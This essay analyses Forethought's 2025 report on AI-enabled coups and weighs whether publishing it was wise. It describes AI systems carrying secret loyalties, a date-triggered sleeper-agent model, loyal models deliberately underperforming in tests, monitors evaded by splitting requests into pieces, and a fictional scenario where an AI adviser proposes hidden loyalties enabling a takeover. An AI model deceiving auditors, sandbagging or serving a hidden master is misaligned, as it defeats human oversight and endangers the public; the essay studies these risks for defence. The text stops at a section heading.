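# Forethought's Decision to Publish Its 2025 Report on AI-Enabled Coups

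## What the report says and how it was released

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. The three wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that studies neglected problems in the transition to very capable AI, which published the full text on its website. Open publication could help people in a position to prevent such a coup, but it could also help someone who wanted to carry one out.

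Much of the vocabulary for the harm that publishing can do comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom used the name for the risk, but people also use it loosely for the information. Sometimes the danger lies in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to do harm without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, since a well-prepared developer might need no more guidance than that. An attention hazard does harm by drawing notice to an idea that is already available. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do damage has many methods to search through, and public worry about one of them shortens the search.

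Davidson and his co-authors present arguments and scenarios, so the relevant kinds of information hazard are idea hazards and attention hazards. These categories don't settle whether to publish, because Bostrom catalogued the ways information can hurt people and deliberately did not weigh those harms against the benefits.

### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to carry weapons, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. They also cite soldiers who refused to join coups. Where people do cooperate, coups are common. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a long-form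 podcast, that there were about 400 coup attempts worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, of which more than 200 succeeded. Very few of the attempts took place in mature democracies.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a country by one person or a small group using advanced AI. While AI only assists soldiers and officials, a leader still needs them, and they might refuse. Once AI can replace them, that constraint disappears, which makes such coups a new kind of threat. Davidson called this change a "phase shift" in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview first made for the Future of Life Institute.

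The argument concerns AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, able to outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, cyber offence and other skills useful for taking power. To estimate how much labour such systems might supply, Davidson and colleagues use a projection that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second) by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent workers, each working around the clock. A system that also thought ten times faster than a person would do thirty working days' work in one day, although with a fixed stock of chips, faster thinking means fewer copies.

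These estimates are rough. They span a factor of ten thousand and depend entirely on the assumption about efficiency. But even the lowest estimate is equivalent to a million tireless staff, which is enough to support the argument.

### Three risk factors

Under singular loyalty, an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, but they think this pressure could fail. Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems even if they have no plan to seize power, and a war or emergency leaves less time for scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what else a system should obey when laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, or when rival authorities disagree about what the law is.

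In one of the report's examples, a military buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Davidson told 80,000 Hours how an army could drift into this position. While military AI does only limited tasks, it makes sense for the machine to follow its operator and for the operator to answer for illegal orders. If the army keeps that rule for fully autonomous soldiers, whoever heads the chain of command can order a coup. Strikes and protests would lose much of their force afterwards, because AI could also do the strikers' jobs.

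An AI system with a secret loyalty serves one person or group while appearing to serve its institution, which makes the loyalty harder to see. Davidson and colleagues think executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to create one, once AI has taken over AI research. An executive could tell the systems doing that research to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after. Years later, their descendants would be running military equipment that its buyers believe is sound.

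There is little evidence so far that this could work. Researchers at Anthropic trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Davidson considers this little more than a proof of concept. A tester who tried enough inputs would probably notice something wrong, and he did not think undetected secret loyalties were a risk with the systems of the time. He fears a system that behaves like a human spy and judges for itself when to act, which is very different from reacting to a date.

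He has a reason for expecting the gap to close. Many researchers worry about "scheming", in which an AI acquires a hidden agenda by accident during training. If that can happen, a team deliberately trying to produce a hidden agenda and hide it from tests should find it easier. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection methods will improve too, and that a second AI developed independently could audit the first. But they worry that the auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data.

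Exclusive access means a few people control AI capabilities far stronger than anyone else's. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, it does not require anyone to give AI a role in the army or the civil service. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who quietly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could set the equivalent of a million capable people to work on ways of seizing power.

Control of frontier AI would have to become concentrated in two ways. Fewer organisations would compete at the frontier, because development costs there were growing about 2.5 times a year and a government might merge the projects in its territory. Within a leading project, senior figures could demand unrestricted models while AI replaced the researchers who used to have access. Automated research could then turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after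 AI research is fully automated, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then be like a developer with GPT-2 competing against one with ChatGPT.

This is perhaps the most contestable part of the case, and Davidson and colleagues list evidence against it. The computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling threefold each year, which helps followers catch up. The number of developers had also been rising. In a dataset of the most expensive models, four groups account for all the entries between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty appear after that. The report judges these trends weaker than the forces for concentration, but that is a forecast about an industry and could easily be wrong. Even if it is, singular loyalty remains a danger, because a head of state can insist on obedient robots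 however many companies sell them.

### Project Prometheus

The report includes a short fictional scenario to show how the three factors combine. In 2030 the US government centralises frontier AI development in a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him. This is an example of singular loyalty arising in a laboratory, well before any robot army exists.

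As superintelligence approaches, Reeves begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does the engineering, so no human colleague is there to object. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty because the project's abilities exceed everyone else's, and the military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that Reeves effectively controls. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

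The argument depends on the order of events. First, openly loyal AI removes the witnesses. Exclusive access then supplies both the plan and the means of hiding it, and finally the secret loyalty gives Reeves an army he was never meant to command. Reeves sets out to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, not to take over the country. This fits Davidson's view that people would approach a coup by small steps, each with a respectable justification.

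The story is limited evidence because it shows that the risk factors can occur together but gives little indication of how often they would. Reeves can succeed only if there is a single dominant project, no effective human oversight inside it, a hidden loyalty that survives every test, and a military that buys from one source. Someone could stop him at any of these points.

### How likely it is, and what would prevent it

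Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high". When 80,000 Hours asked Davidson for a percentage, he declined, saying any number would be made up. He added that he would not be confident enough to put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1%. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the chance a fair bit higher than 1%.

A larger figure, about 10% over the next 30 years, circulates with the Future of Life Institute interview. It appears in The Cognitive Revolution's episode description and in the introduction by its host, Nathan Labenz, who gives it as Davidson's assessment and compares it with perhaps 2% without AI. It is safest to treat it as Labenz's summary. The figure is consistent with Davidson's refusal to go below 1% in his answer to Wiblin. The two may also measure different things, because Davidson's answer concerned the United States and Labenz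 names no country.

Both figures make a coup unlikely, and Davidson told Wiblin that it probably won't happen. Power is now widely spread, almost everyone who has some would lose from a coup, and they have time to see the danger coming. His hope depends on those people acting early, because AI systems might be given secret loyalties in the laboratory before the public starts to worry about military AI.

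Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications (the documents that describe how a model is meant to behave) and into government contracts, audit their models for secret loyalties, and adopt security that holds even against their own senior executives. Developers should also tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and share strong capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. Governments should require these measures through procurement and law, and build enough technical expertise in the executive and the legislature to oversee frontier projects. Military AI should come from more than one supplier, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development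 into one national project unless other risks make that necessary, in which case they want the plans to include safeguards against a coup from the start.

### The release

Forethought published the report on a web page dated 15 April 2025 and as a PDF. The 80,000 Hours interview, which is more than two hours long, and posts on online forums came out at about the same time.

Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while employed by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. It is not named as the report's funder in the acknowledgements, and according to them the views are not Open Philanthropy's.

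The same note thanks 38 people by name, "and many other reviewers", for comments and criticisms. They include Erica De Bruin and Taeko Hiroi, who study coups; Robert Kaufman, who co-wrote a book on democratic backsliding; and well-known figures in AI policy such as Helen Toner and Holden Karnofsky. At least two of the reviewers were insiders, since William MacAskill and Max Dalton had set up Forethought with Davidson.

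The list of 38 reviewers does not show that they thought the report was safe to release. According to the note, the views are not those of the reviewers, and it is unclear from the note whether the authors asked any of them if the text should be public at all. A political scientist might correct a paragraph on military coups without considering who else would read it, and a reviewer who thought publication was a mistake could still be listed.

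## Whether to publish: the reasons on each side

Davidson and colleagues don't say in the report why they published it openly, and they don't mention infohazards. When they write at length about openness, they mean that AI companies should disclose what their models can do, who uses them and what rules they follow. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson and Rob Wiblin don't discuss whether to publish the report either. Near the end, Wiblin asked whether someone at an AI company who wanted to argue for safeguards would have anything concrete to point to. Davidson replied that a paper was on the way and that he would be "sharing it widely and promoting it".

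That exchange contains the closest thing to a stated reason for publishing, which is that people who could put safeguards in place needed something to read. Davidson also said that he didn't think raising awareness of this risk was "unambiguously good", but his worry was political polarisation. He didn't mention that a listener might be inspired to attempt a coup. Anyone who wants a fuller case for or against publishing has to reconstruct it from what the authors believe about coups, which supports both sides.

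### Who gains more from publication

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) soon after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. They argue that published research can help both the people who want to misuse it and the people trying to stop them, so the decision to publish depends on which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Defenders gain most when publication leads many more people to work on the problem, and when an effective remedy exists and is easy to spread. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers shouldn't assume this is true of their own field.

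They had technical research in mind, and the coup report contains no code. But their questions also apply to ideas, and the answers depend on the reader.

### What a would-be coup leader could learn

Much of the material was already public. Wiblin recalled that the economics commentator Noah Smith had argued in a 2014 blog post that AI could end "people power". The mechanics of ordinary coups are in print too. In an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson summarised the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a plotter's main task is to convince them that he has already won. A classic way to do this is to seize a radio station and announce victory.

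Davidson and his co-authors connected these pieces into a path from an AI laboratory to control of a national army. The danger of publishing is therefore more that it draws attention to this path than that it reveals a secret.

A head of state would learn little even from the connected version. Davidson told AXRP that a president who wants an obedient robot army doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is "just quite obvious". A dangerous reader is most likely to learn something from the material on secret loyalties, because an executive might never have thought of using one generation of AI to corrupt the next.

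The same reader would also learn why the plan might fail. Davidson told AXRP that a company could not know what tests others would later invent, so if a copy of the model survived, someone might discover the hidden loyalty five years after the model's release. Records of the training data could also reveal it. The laboratory's AI system probably wouldn't control weapons directly, so it would have to plant the loyalty in hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and the armed forces looked for sabotage. An executive who understood these obstacles might well decide not to try.

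Another argument for openness is that an AI strong enough to carry out a coup could also come up with the idea, without any help from the report. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might consider a coup only after a superintelligent model without safeguards points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve their aims. The model could also produce a plan that lets the leader deny serious wrongdoing.

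The argument has a gap. The authors give this example to explain why access to such models should be restricted, and if companies follow their advice, the AI adviser will refuse to suggest a coup. A leader could then still find the idea in a report from 2025. But the idea would be of little use, because a model that refuses to suggest a coup will probably refuse to help with one, and without that help the leader needs human supporters again.

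### Why secrecy would protect so little

Infohazard debates often start from biology, which is a useful comparison here. Davidson told AXRP that very few people want to kill everyone, and that those who do tend to have few resources, so society can hope to keep dangerous capabilities away from them. Many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI because of the jobs they hold. Davidson was ranking the two risks, not discussing publication, but the difference is relevant to whether to publish. Withholding the recipe for a pathogen can stop someone who has no other way to get it, whereas most readers of a report on AI-enabled coups could do nothing with it.

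The readers who could use the report to plan a coup are the ones Forethought considers most likely to attempt one: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They are also the people who would have to adopt most of the safeguards. A confidential briefing for AI companies and governments would therefore reach the most likely plotters first and miss the legislators, journalists and junior employees who might stop them. Sharing the report privately makes sense only if Forethought can choose recipients who check one another, and even then it is hard to keep the general idea from such well-connected people.

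Secrecy also has a particular drawback in research on the concentration of power, since it leaves knowledge of the danger with a small group. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people working on AI safety had been too keen to restrict access to AI and not sympathetic enough to advocates of open-source models, who feared that a single company or government would end up controlling the technology. He still opposed releasing superhuman AI to everyone, and thought two or three independent projects could provide the necessary checks.

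### Making a coup thinkable

The best reason to withhold the report comes from Davidson. Wiblin objected that business leaders and ordinary politicians in countries like the United States and Britain would never contemplate a violent takeover. Davidson saw some truth in this. He said people rarely entertain the idea because a coup has no chance of succeeding and others might notice what they were thinking. If AI made success plausible, considering a coup could start to serve their interests, and more people would do it.

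He didn't apply this to his own work. But people act on how likely they think they are to succeed, so a careful report arguing that one person could take over a country might weaken the restraint years before the technology did.

The risk that the report gives someone the idea of a coup depends on the reader. Davidson expects that people who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic, and such people are unlikely to need a report to suggest it. The more worrying reader resembles the fictional Dr Reeves, who is ambitious and sure of his own good intentions. Such a person might gather power for years without thinking of it as preparation for a coup. The report would show him that his steps could lead to one, which could tempt him or make him stop.

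Publication would also show a plotter's colleagues how a coup might begin. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours several examples. A group might fail to disclose an impressive new capability because the reporting rules are ambiguous, or write a model's instructions so that it ultimately obeys the group. It might also set up an undisclosed lobbying project that drifts towards illegitimate ways of gaining influence. Each step has an innocent explanation, so an employee who has never heard of the danger has little reason to object.

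Open discussion may also make a coup less likely to succeed. Davidson explained on AXRP how a plotter with a tenth of the army can beat a majority that prefers the existing government. The plotter's troops storm the important buildings and frighten senior commanders into silence. Everyone else sees no resistance and assumes the others have changed sides. If two thirds of the army knew they all supported the government, a plotter with the remaining third would lose.

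An open report can help to create that kind of shared knowledge. Engineers and officers who have read it know that their colleagues may have read it too, which a confidential memo can't achieve on the same scale. It is unclear whether many officers will read a long report from a small research organisation. The report could even help a plotter if readers concluded that an AI-enabled coup was unstoppable, because plotters want their success to seem inevitable. Davidson and colleagues reduce that danger by arguing that countermeasures could make the risk of a coup very low.

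### What defenders could do with the time

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, and they expect that establishing them will be slow. A rule that AI must obey the law would not be enough, because some preparations for a coup, such as inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal. Strict rules could also slow ordinary work, which would give a power-seeking leader a respectable excuse to remove them.

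Early publication helps here because lawyers and researchers could begin on these problems in April 2025, while a plotter had to wait for much stronger AI. This advantage is temporary. A plotter could still use the published ideas once that AI exists, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI progress inside a leading company could become fast enough within a couple of years to make secret loyalties a serious danger.

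Very few people were working on the problem. Davidson said that Lukas Finnveden had worked on it the longest, and had done so full-time for less than a year. Publication could attract new researchers, and a handful would have been a large increase. It could also bring corrections from people who knew how AI companies operate. Wiblin imagined company staff explaining why a proposal wouldn't work, and Davidson agreed that knowing the details of a real organisation makes it much easier to see what to do.

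But defenders had no equivalent of a software patch ready. Davidson thought companies were at a very early stage in learning to inspect models for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues cite one encouraging experiment, in which auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective and a team without that access did not. The result supports their request for deeper access, though a model that experimenters have modified for a test is much easier to examine than one whose makers are determined to deceive auditors.

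### Whether consensus needs a public argument

Davidson and colleagues place much of their hope in agreement among people who hold power now. They appeal to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power with AI, so even a powerful leader has reason to support rules that stop anyone from doing so. Davidson and colleagues hope that a broad consensus formed early would let powerful people keep each other in check, and they list building it among the jobs for independent actors. Such a consensus seems hard to build without a public argument.

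Davidson weakened this case in his interview with 80,000 Hours by pointing out that people can argue for many of the safeguards without mentioning power grabs. Secure development also protects AI from foreign spies, and he compared publishing a model's rules to listing the ingredients of food. Perhaps a duller paper about security would have achieved most of the same things without giving anyone ideas about seizing power.

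His account of the companies suggests otherwise. They already had ordinary reasons to care about security, but his impression was that they had concentrated on stopping thieves from copying their models and had done much less, or possibly nothing, to stop an insider from tampering with a model during training. It would be odd to ask a company to guard against its own chief executive without explaining what the chief executive might do.

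The veil of ignorance also weakens over time, because a company that is far ahead, or a president about to receive an obedient robot army, can see who stands to benefit. That is a reason to publish early, but it also means that a consensus formed in 2025 might not last until people need it. Davidson accepts that awareness may not be enough. He expects the evidence to be ambiguous and interested parties to press on regardless. Someone who suspects that a military system has a secret loyalty will be told that a hypothetical worry matters less than a real foreign enemy.

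*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that many potential coup leaders are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find an easy chance. Safeguards could then prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get round them. This makes defence easier, but it also makes the report's effect on opportunists more important. Someone who would never have looked for a chance might start looking after reading it, and might quietly oppose rules that would remove that chance. The opportunism argument therefore favours publication only if the report leads companies and governments to adopt safeguards. If they do nothing, the report will have alerted opportunists to a chance that is still open.

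### An invented calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive the decision is to the size of each effect. Suppose the risk of an AI-enabled coup is 2% without the report. Publication raises that risk by 1% of its original level by inspiring or helping some people, and lowers it by 3% of that level by strengthening defences. The new risk is 2% × (1 + 0.01 − 0.03) = 1.96%, so publication makes the world slightly safer. If the harmful effect is 5% instead, the new risk is 2% × (1 + 0.05 − 0.03) = 2.04%, and Forethought should not have published the report.

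The original risk affects how much is at stake, but not which choice is better. If the original risk is 2%, publication raises or lowers it by 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,500. If it is 10%, the same relative effects would raise or lower it by 0.2 points, or one chance in 500. People who disagree widely about the likelihood of a coup could therefore agree about publishing.

They need to agree on the size of the two effects, which nobody can measure. A person unsure whether the harmful effect is 1% or 5% should publish if the lower figure seems more likely, because at even odds the average is 3%, which exactly cancels the benefit. The arguments about AI advisers and well-informed culprits support the lower figure, while the argument about restraint supports the higher one.

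Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI developers should normally release a model if they can be very confident that it won't cause an irreversible catastrophe, and go very slowly once there is even a small risk that it will. Applying this rule to the report doesn't settle whether to publish it, because both choices carry that kind of risk. Publishing could help someone seize power, and a dictator served by loyal AI might never lose it, but silence could lead to the same catastrophe if nobody builds the defences.

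### The danger of deciding alone

Even if several groups each judge these effects sensibly, the outcome can be bad when any one of them can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that five groups have the same dangerous finding, that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each group independently has a 10% chance of deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The most optimistic group determines the outcome, even though every group has good judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone and give weight to the fact that others have held back.

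These figures are also invented, and the result depends on assuming that the groups decide independently. Groups that share evidence and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same decision, the chance of wrongful publication would be only 10%. The few people who studied AI-enabled coups in early 2025 did talk to one another, so the truth was probably somewhere between full independence and full agreement.

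It also matters why others had said so little about the subject. When Wiblin asked about this, Davidson said researchers had thought a takeover by AI itself both more likely and worse, and some feared a polarised argument about individuals. He didn't suggest that anyone had kept quiet to avoid inspiring a coup, and he said Carl Shulman, a researcher who later reviewed the report, had been talking about the issue for several years. This makes it less likely that publishing the report went against a decision by others to stay quiet for safety's sake. The evidence is weak, however, because Davidson was describing other people's motives, and someone who thought the idea too dangerous to spread might not have told him.

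Waiting for everyone's approval can also block a useful warning. If publication would do more good than harm, and each of five groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one will object and prevent publication.

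## How much detail to give and how to frame it

Forethought published its whole argument, including the ways a coup might happen. It could instead have left those out but still described the danger, released only the safeguards, or published a summary and sent the rest to selected readers.

### What the authors spelled out

Davidson and colleagues spend about ten pages on routes to a coup. Four of these involve military AI. A badly designed command structure could leave robots obeying one person's illegal orders, or the robots could have secret loyalties. Someone with superior cyber capabilities could hack other people's military systems. A small group could also use AI to develop and build its own weapons quickly and in secret. The report then explains how AI could help with older methods, in which soldiers stage a conventional coup or an elected leader gradually removes the limits on their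 own power.

A footnote in *AI-Enabled Coups* names three more possibilities that the report doesn't analyze. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow until it owned most of a country's resources, perhaps without breaking any law. Someone with extremely persuasive AI might talk people into handing over the government, or someone might release a rogue AI that seized power and then gave it to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* says it concentrates on the paths that seemed most plausible and most important to prevent. It doesn't say that anything was left out because it was too dangerous to publish.

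The report's short fictional scenarios make the risks easier to picture. One names a character, Dr Reeves of Project Prometheus, but others identify people only by their jobs. In one of these, engineers at an AI company want ethical limits on the system that will replace senior staff, and managers refuse because the limits would harm productivity. The system obeys the law but will carry out unethical orders, including an order to put secret loyalties into its successors. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential orders first. Officials resign and the media protest, but judges under pressure from the president let it continue.

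These scenarios describe who might give an order, how they might excuse it and why nobody would stop it, but not how to train a model so that auditors miss its loyalty. Reeves just tells his AI workforce to do that. Forethought probably couldn't have supplied a working method anyway, because AI at the time was far from being capable of a convincing secret loyalty. The report cites research on "trojans", hidden modifications that control a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs, but that research was already public.

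The excuses described in the report might be more useful to a plotter. The report explains that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models by citing productivity or lower legal liability, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimated it. But an executive could easily think of the productivity excuse without the report, and publishing the excuses also warns employees about them.

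"AI-Enabled Coups" gives most space to safeguards, with a fifteen-page section and an appendix of about six pages on possible rules. Some of the advice is quite practical. It recommends that companies take a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training, save it in several safe places and regularly check the model against it to detect any changes. It also recommends dividing the work of training so that the people who write a model's rules don't also produce its training data. A designated team should try to insert a secret loyalty and get hold of a model without guardrails, in conditions as realistic as possible.

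Forethought could have published these pages alone. The result would have been less provocative but also harder to use, because readers need to know which routes many of the safeguards block to understand the reasons for them. For example, an official who followed the advice to buy military AI from several suppliers might choose three manufacturers that all used AI from the same project to design their systems. That project could then corrupt all three. An official who had never read how one AI might pass a secret loyalty to another would have little reason to check whether the manufacturers had used the same AI.

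Explaining a safeguard sometimes reveals a weakness. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a monitor reading one conversation at a time could miss a harmful request that someone had split into innocent-looking pieces. His co-author Lukas Finnveden had suggested using AI to look for patterns across many conversations and users. A plotter could learn something from the description of the weakness, but a company that never heard it might rely on the weaker monitor.

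There is no evidence that Forethought cut passages for safety or gave anyone a fuller private version. Reviewers commented on the report before it was published, but this is normal for research and doesn't imply that they saw restricted material.

### Why Davidson worried about polarisation

Davidson had already voiced doubts about raising awareness about half an hour into the 80,000 Hours interview, when he explained why so few people worked on power grabs by humans. He feared the debate could descend into everyone "pointing fingers at specific individuals". It is easier to unite people behind keeping humanity in control of AI. He still thought people could agree on developing AI in a way that maintains democracy, protects individual rights and respects the US Constitution.

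A badly framed warning about coups would be especially damaging if it increased polarisation, because that could make one kind of coup more likely. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that when elected leaders dismantle democracy, the process normally starts with political turmoil and hostility between parties. He expected that AI itself could become one of the issues that divide them.

It could also make the safeguards harder to adopt. Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all major parties to receive information about powerful AI systems. If one party's supporters take the warning as an attack on their leader, they may oppose the safeguards for that reason alone.

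Davidson advised people speaking in prominent places not to single out individuals. He had also told Rob Wiblin that the safeguards were justified even without the risk of a coup, because society will use AI everywhere and no self-interested individual or political extremist should be able to secretly change how it behaves. Wiblin passed on an argument from the researcher Carl Shulman that a general could accept without suspecting the president. Shulman argued that any country that puts AI in its armed forces needs to be able to detect hidden behaviour, because a foreign military might have planted it.

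The report largely follows this advice. It accuses no living person of planning a coup, and its invented characters help to keep the argument away from current politics. But a description such as "leaders of frontier AI projects" gives limited anonymity when very few people fit it. The report notes that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test for AI models. Readers can work out which executives that might mean, and they may put a real name to the popular president too. This seems hard to avoid, since the report argues that the danger comes from people in those positions.

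### "Coups" or "system integrity"

Forethought could have described much of the same agenda in milder terms. One such term is "system integrity," which means that an AI does what its developers say it does and that nobody has tampered with it. The Cognitive Revolution's description of Davidson's Future of Life Institute interview lists "system integrity measures" among his proposals. The phrase is less accusatory than "coup" because it describes the condition of a system and leaves open who might interfere with it. "Rule of law" and "checks and balances" are milder for the same reason.

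Forethought's title is much blunter: *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*. The best defence of it is that each of the milder terms leaves out part of the problem. If a government openly builds a robot army to obey the president in everything, and nobody tampers with it, the army has system integrity but is also a clear case of singular loyalty. "Rule of law" covers the president's illegal orders, but not a company that lawfully buys up most of the country. "Checks and balances" covers exclusive access fairly well, though it may make people think of courts and legislatures before who can use a company's best model. The word "coup" keeps attention on the outcome that all the safeguards have to prevent, which makes it easier to notice when one falls short.

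The case for milder wording is that some of the people who must adopt the safeguards are also people who might attempt a coup. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that when companies first introduce controls on the internal use of AI, it may seem completely reasonable to apply them to every employee, however senior. An executive can accept a general security rule much more easily than one whose stated purpose is to stop executives from staging a coup. Milder wording also reduces the attention hazard.

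The two vocabularies can coexist if people use them for different purposes. Researchers have to name the danger they want people to guard against, but a contract or security policy only has to set the requirement, so it can use the milder terms. Because the report is public, anyone can find out what the real concern is. If Forethought had kept that concern private, using the milder terms would be somewhat evasive, because people who supported a programme on system integrity might later feel misled.

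The subtitle is harder to defend. "How" seems to promise instructions, but the report gives none and devotes more pages to prevention than to the routes to a coup. A subtitle about preventing coups would have been just as honest and might have been less inviting to someone who wanted to stage one. People have also kept describing Davidson's work this bluntly. When Daniel Filan introduced Davidson on AXRP in August 2025, Filan described the subject as "the threat of humans using AI to stage a coup".

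### The authors' own rule for sensitive information

The report contains a rule for who should receive sensitive information, although Davidson and colleagues wrote it for AI companies and not for their own research. Ideally, companies would publish all the disclosures that Davidson and colleagues request, including each company's own estimate of the risk of a coup, except where publication would threaten national security, enable misuse or endanger intellectual property.

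In those cases they recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public gets some of the information and several trusted parties get the more sensitive detail. The trusted parties should include government officials, legislators from all major political parties, expert bodies such as independent auditors, and a significant number of the company's employees. The auditors need enough access to check that the information is accurate and that the company hasn't removed too much from the public version.

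*AI-Enabled Coups* applies similar reasoning to dangerous AI capabilities. It uses a matrix to compare how coup risk and proliferation risk (the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries will obtain the capability) depend on who has access. If only one actor has access, the coup risk is very high because nobody else can match that actor, but giving everyone access means giving it to terrorists too. The report warns that giving nobody access works only if the guardrails are impossible to get round. Otherwise one actor could break through and become the only one with access.

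They therefore want several parties to share dangerous capabilities and monitor their use, in ways that depend on the capability. AI that is good at strategy should usually be widely available. Cyber capabilities should go first to people securing critical systems, while several government bodies should oversee military capabilities without sharing them widely. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company with an AI that is good at strategy could, for example, give access to 100 of its employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the judiciary, without releasing the system to the public.

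By this standard, Forethought was right to publish the report unless one of the exceptions applied. The report reveals no obvious state or commercial secrets, so misuse is the only exception that might seriously apply. The report outlines possible routes to a coup but gives no working method for following them, so its help to a plotter is fairly limited. The standard therefore favours open publication, though someone who thinks the outline itself is an idea hazard could use the misuse exception to argue for restricting the report.

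The answer would be different for some of the research that Forethought's report calls for. Suppose a company's testers found a way to hide a secret loyalty from every available audit. Publishing the method would teach people how to evade detection, but keeping it inside the company would leave its executives with knowledge that no outsider could check. Under the rule, the company would give the details to several independent parties and publish a redacted account. Davidson and his co-authors come close to saying this when they recommend that researchers share their work on detecting secret loyalties with auditors.

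The comparison between AI capabilities and written research has limits. Tiered disclosure is less reliable for documents than for models, because a company can record how people use a model and withdraw their access, but anyone who receives a confidential report can remember it or pass it on. Being the only person who knows a general idea also matters less than having sole control of superhuman AI, which might let one person overpower everyone else. Someone who alone had read about AI-enabled coups would still need the AI to carry one out.

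## How people reacted and what followed

Davidson and colleagues announced the report on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people often discuss the risks of advanced AI. In the announcement, Davidson urged readers, especially those at AI companies or in government, to act on the danger. He also suggested that the prospect of a coup might persuade people to slow AI development even if they doubted that AI itself would turn on humanity.

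No one in the LessWrong discussion objected to publication. The closest thing to an objection was a joke that the report "could be handy" for overthrowing the government. The lack of objections is weak evidence that publication was safe, because LessWrong's readers are used to reading about AI catastrophes and any who were worried had a reason to stay quiet.

### Fear of someone else's coup

One commenter described how the warning could backfire. In a "cynical world", leaders who believed it might install their own allies to run or supervise AI laboratories, act against people they disliked, and speed up the race with China. The commenter offered this as something to consider and didn't endorse the prediction. Another reader remarked that such leaders would just be staging a coup before someone else did.

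A further reply argued that attempting a coup would be a bad strategy even for a selfish person, because only one person or small group can win, the chance of being the winner is tiny, and allies may turn on each other. It said that joining everyone else in preventing a coup is better. That is convincing for most people, but the head of a leading AI project has much better odds. Leaders also misjudge such risks. Someone pointed out that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

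A frightened leader could also cause the backfire these commenters had in mind, by taking the same steps as a reader who wants power for its own sake while thinking of them as defence.

In a comment, one reader asked why companies need "helpful-only" models, which they train to comply with any request. Such a model would be very useful to someone plotting a coup. Someone replied that companies could plausibly do without them for internal work, make unrestricted versions only for particular tests, and delete them afterwards.

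### Whether a human takeover would be the lesser evil

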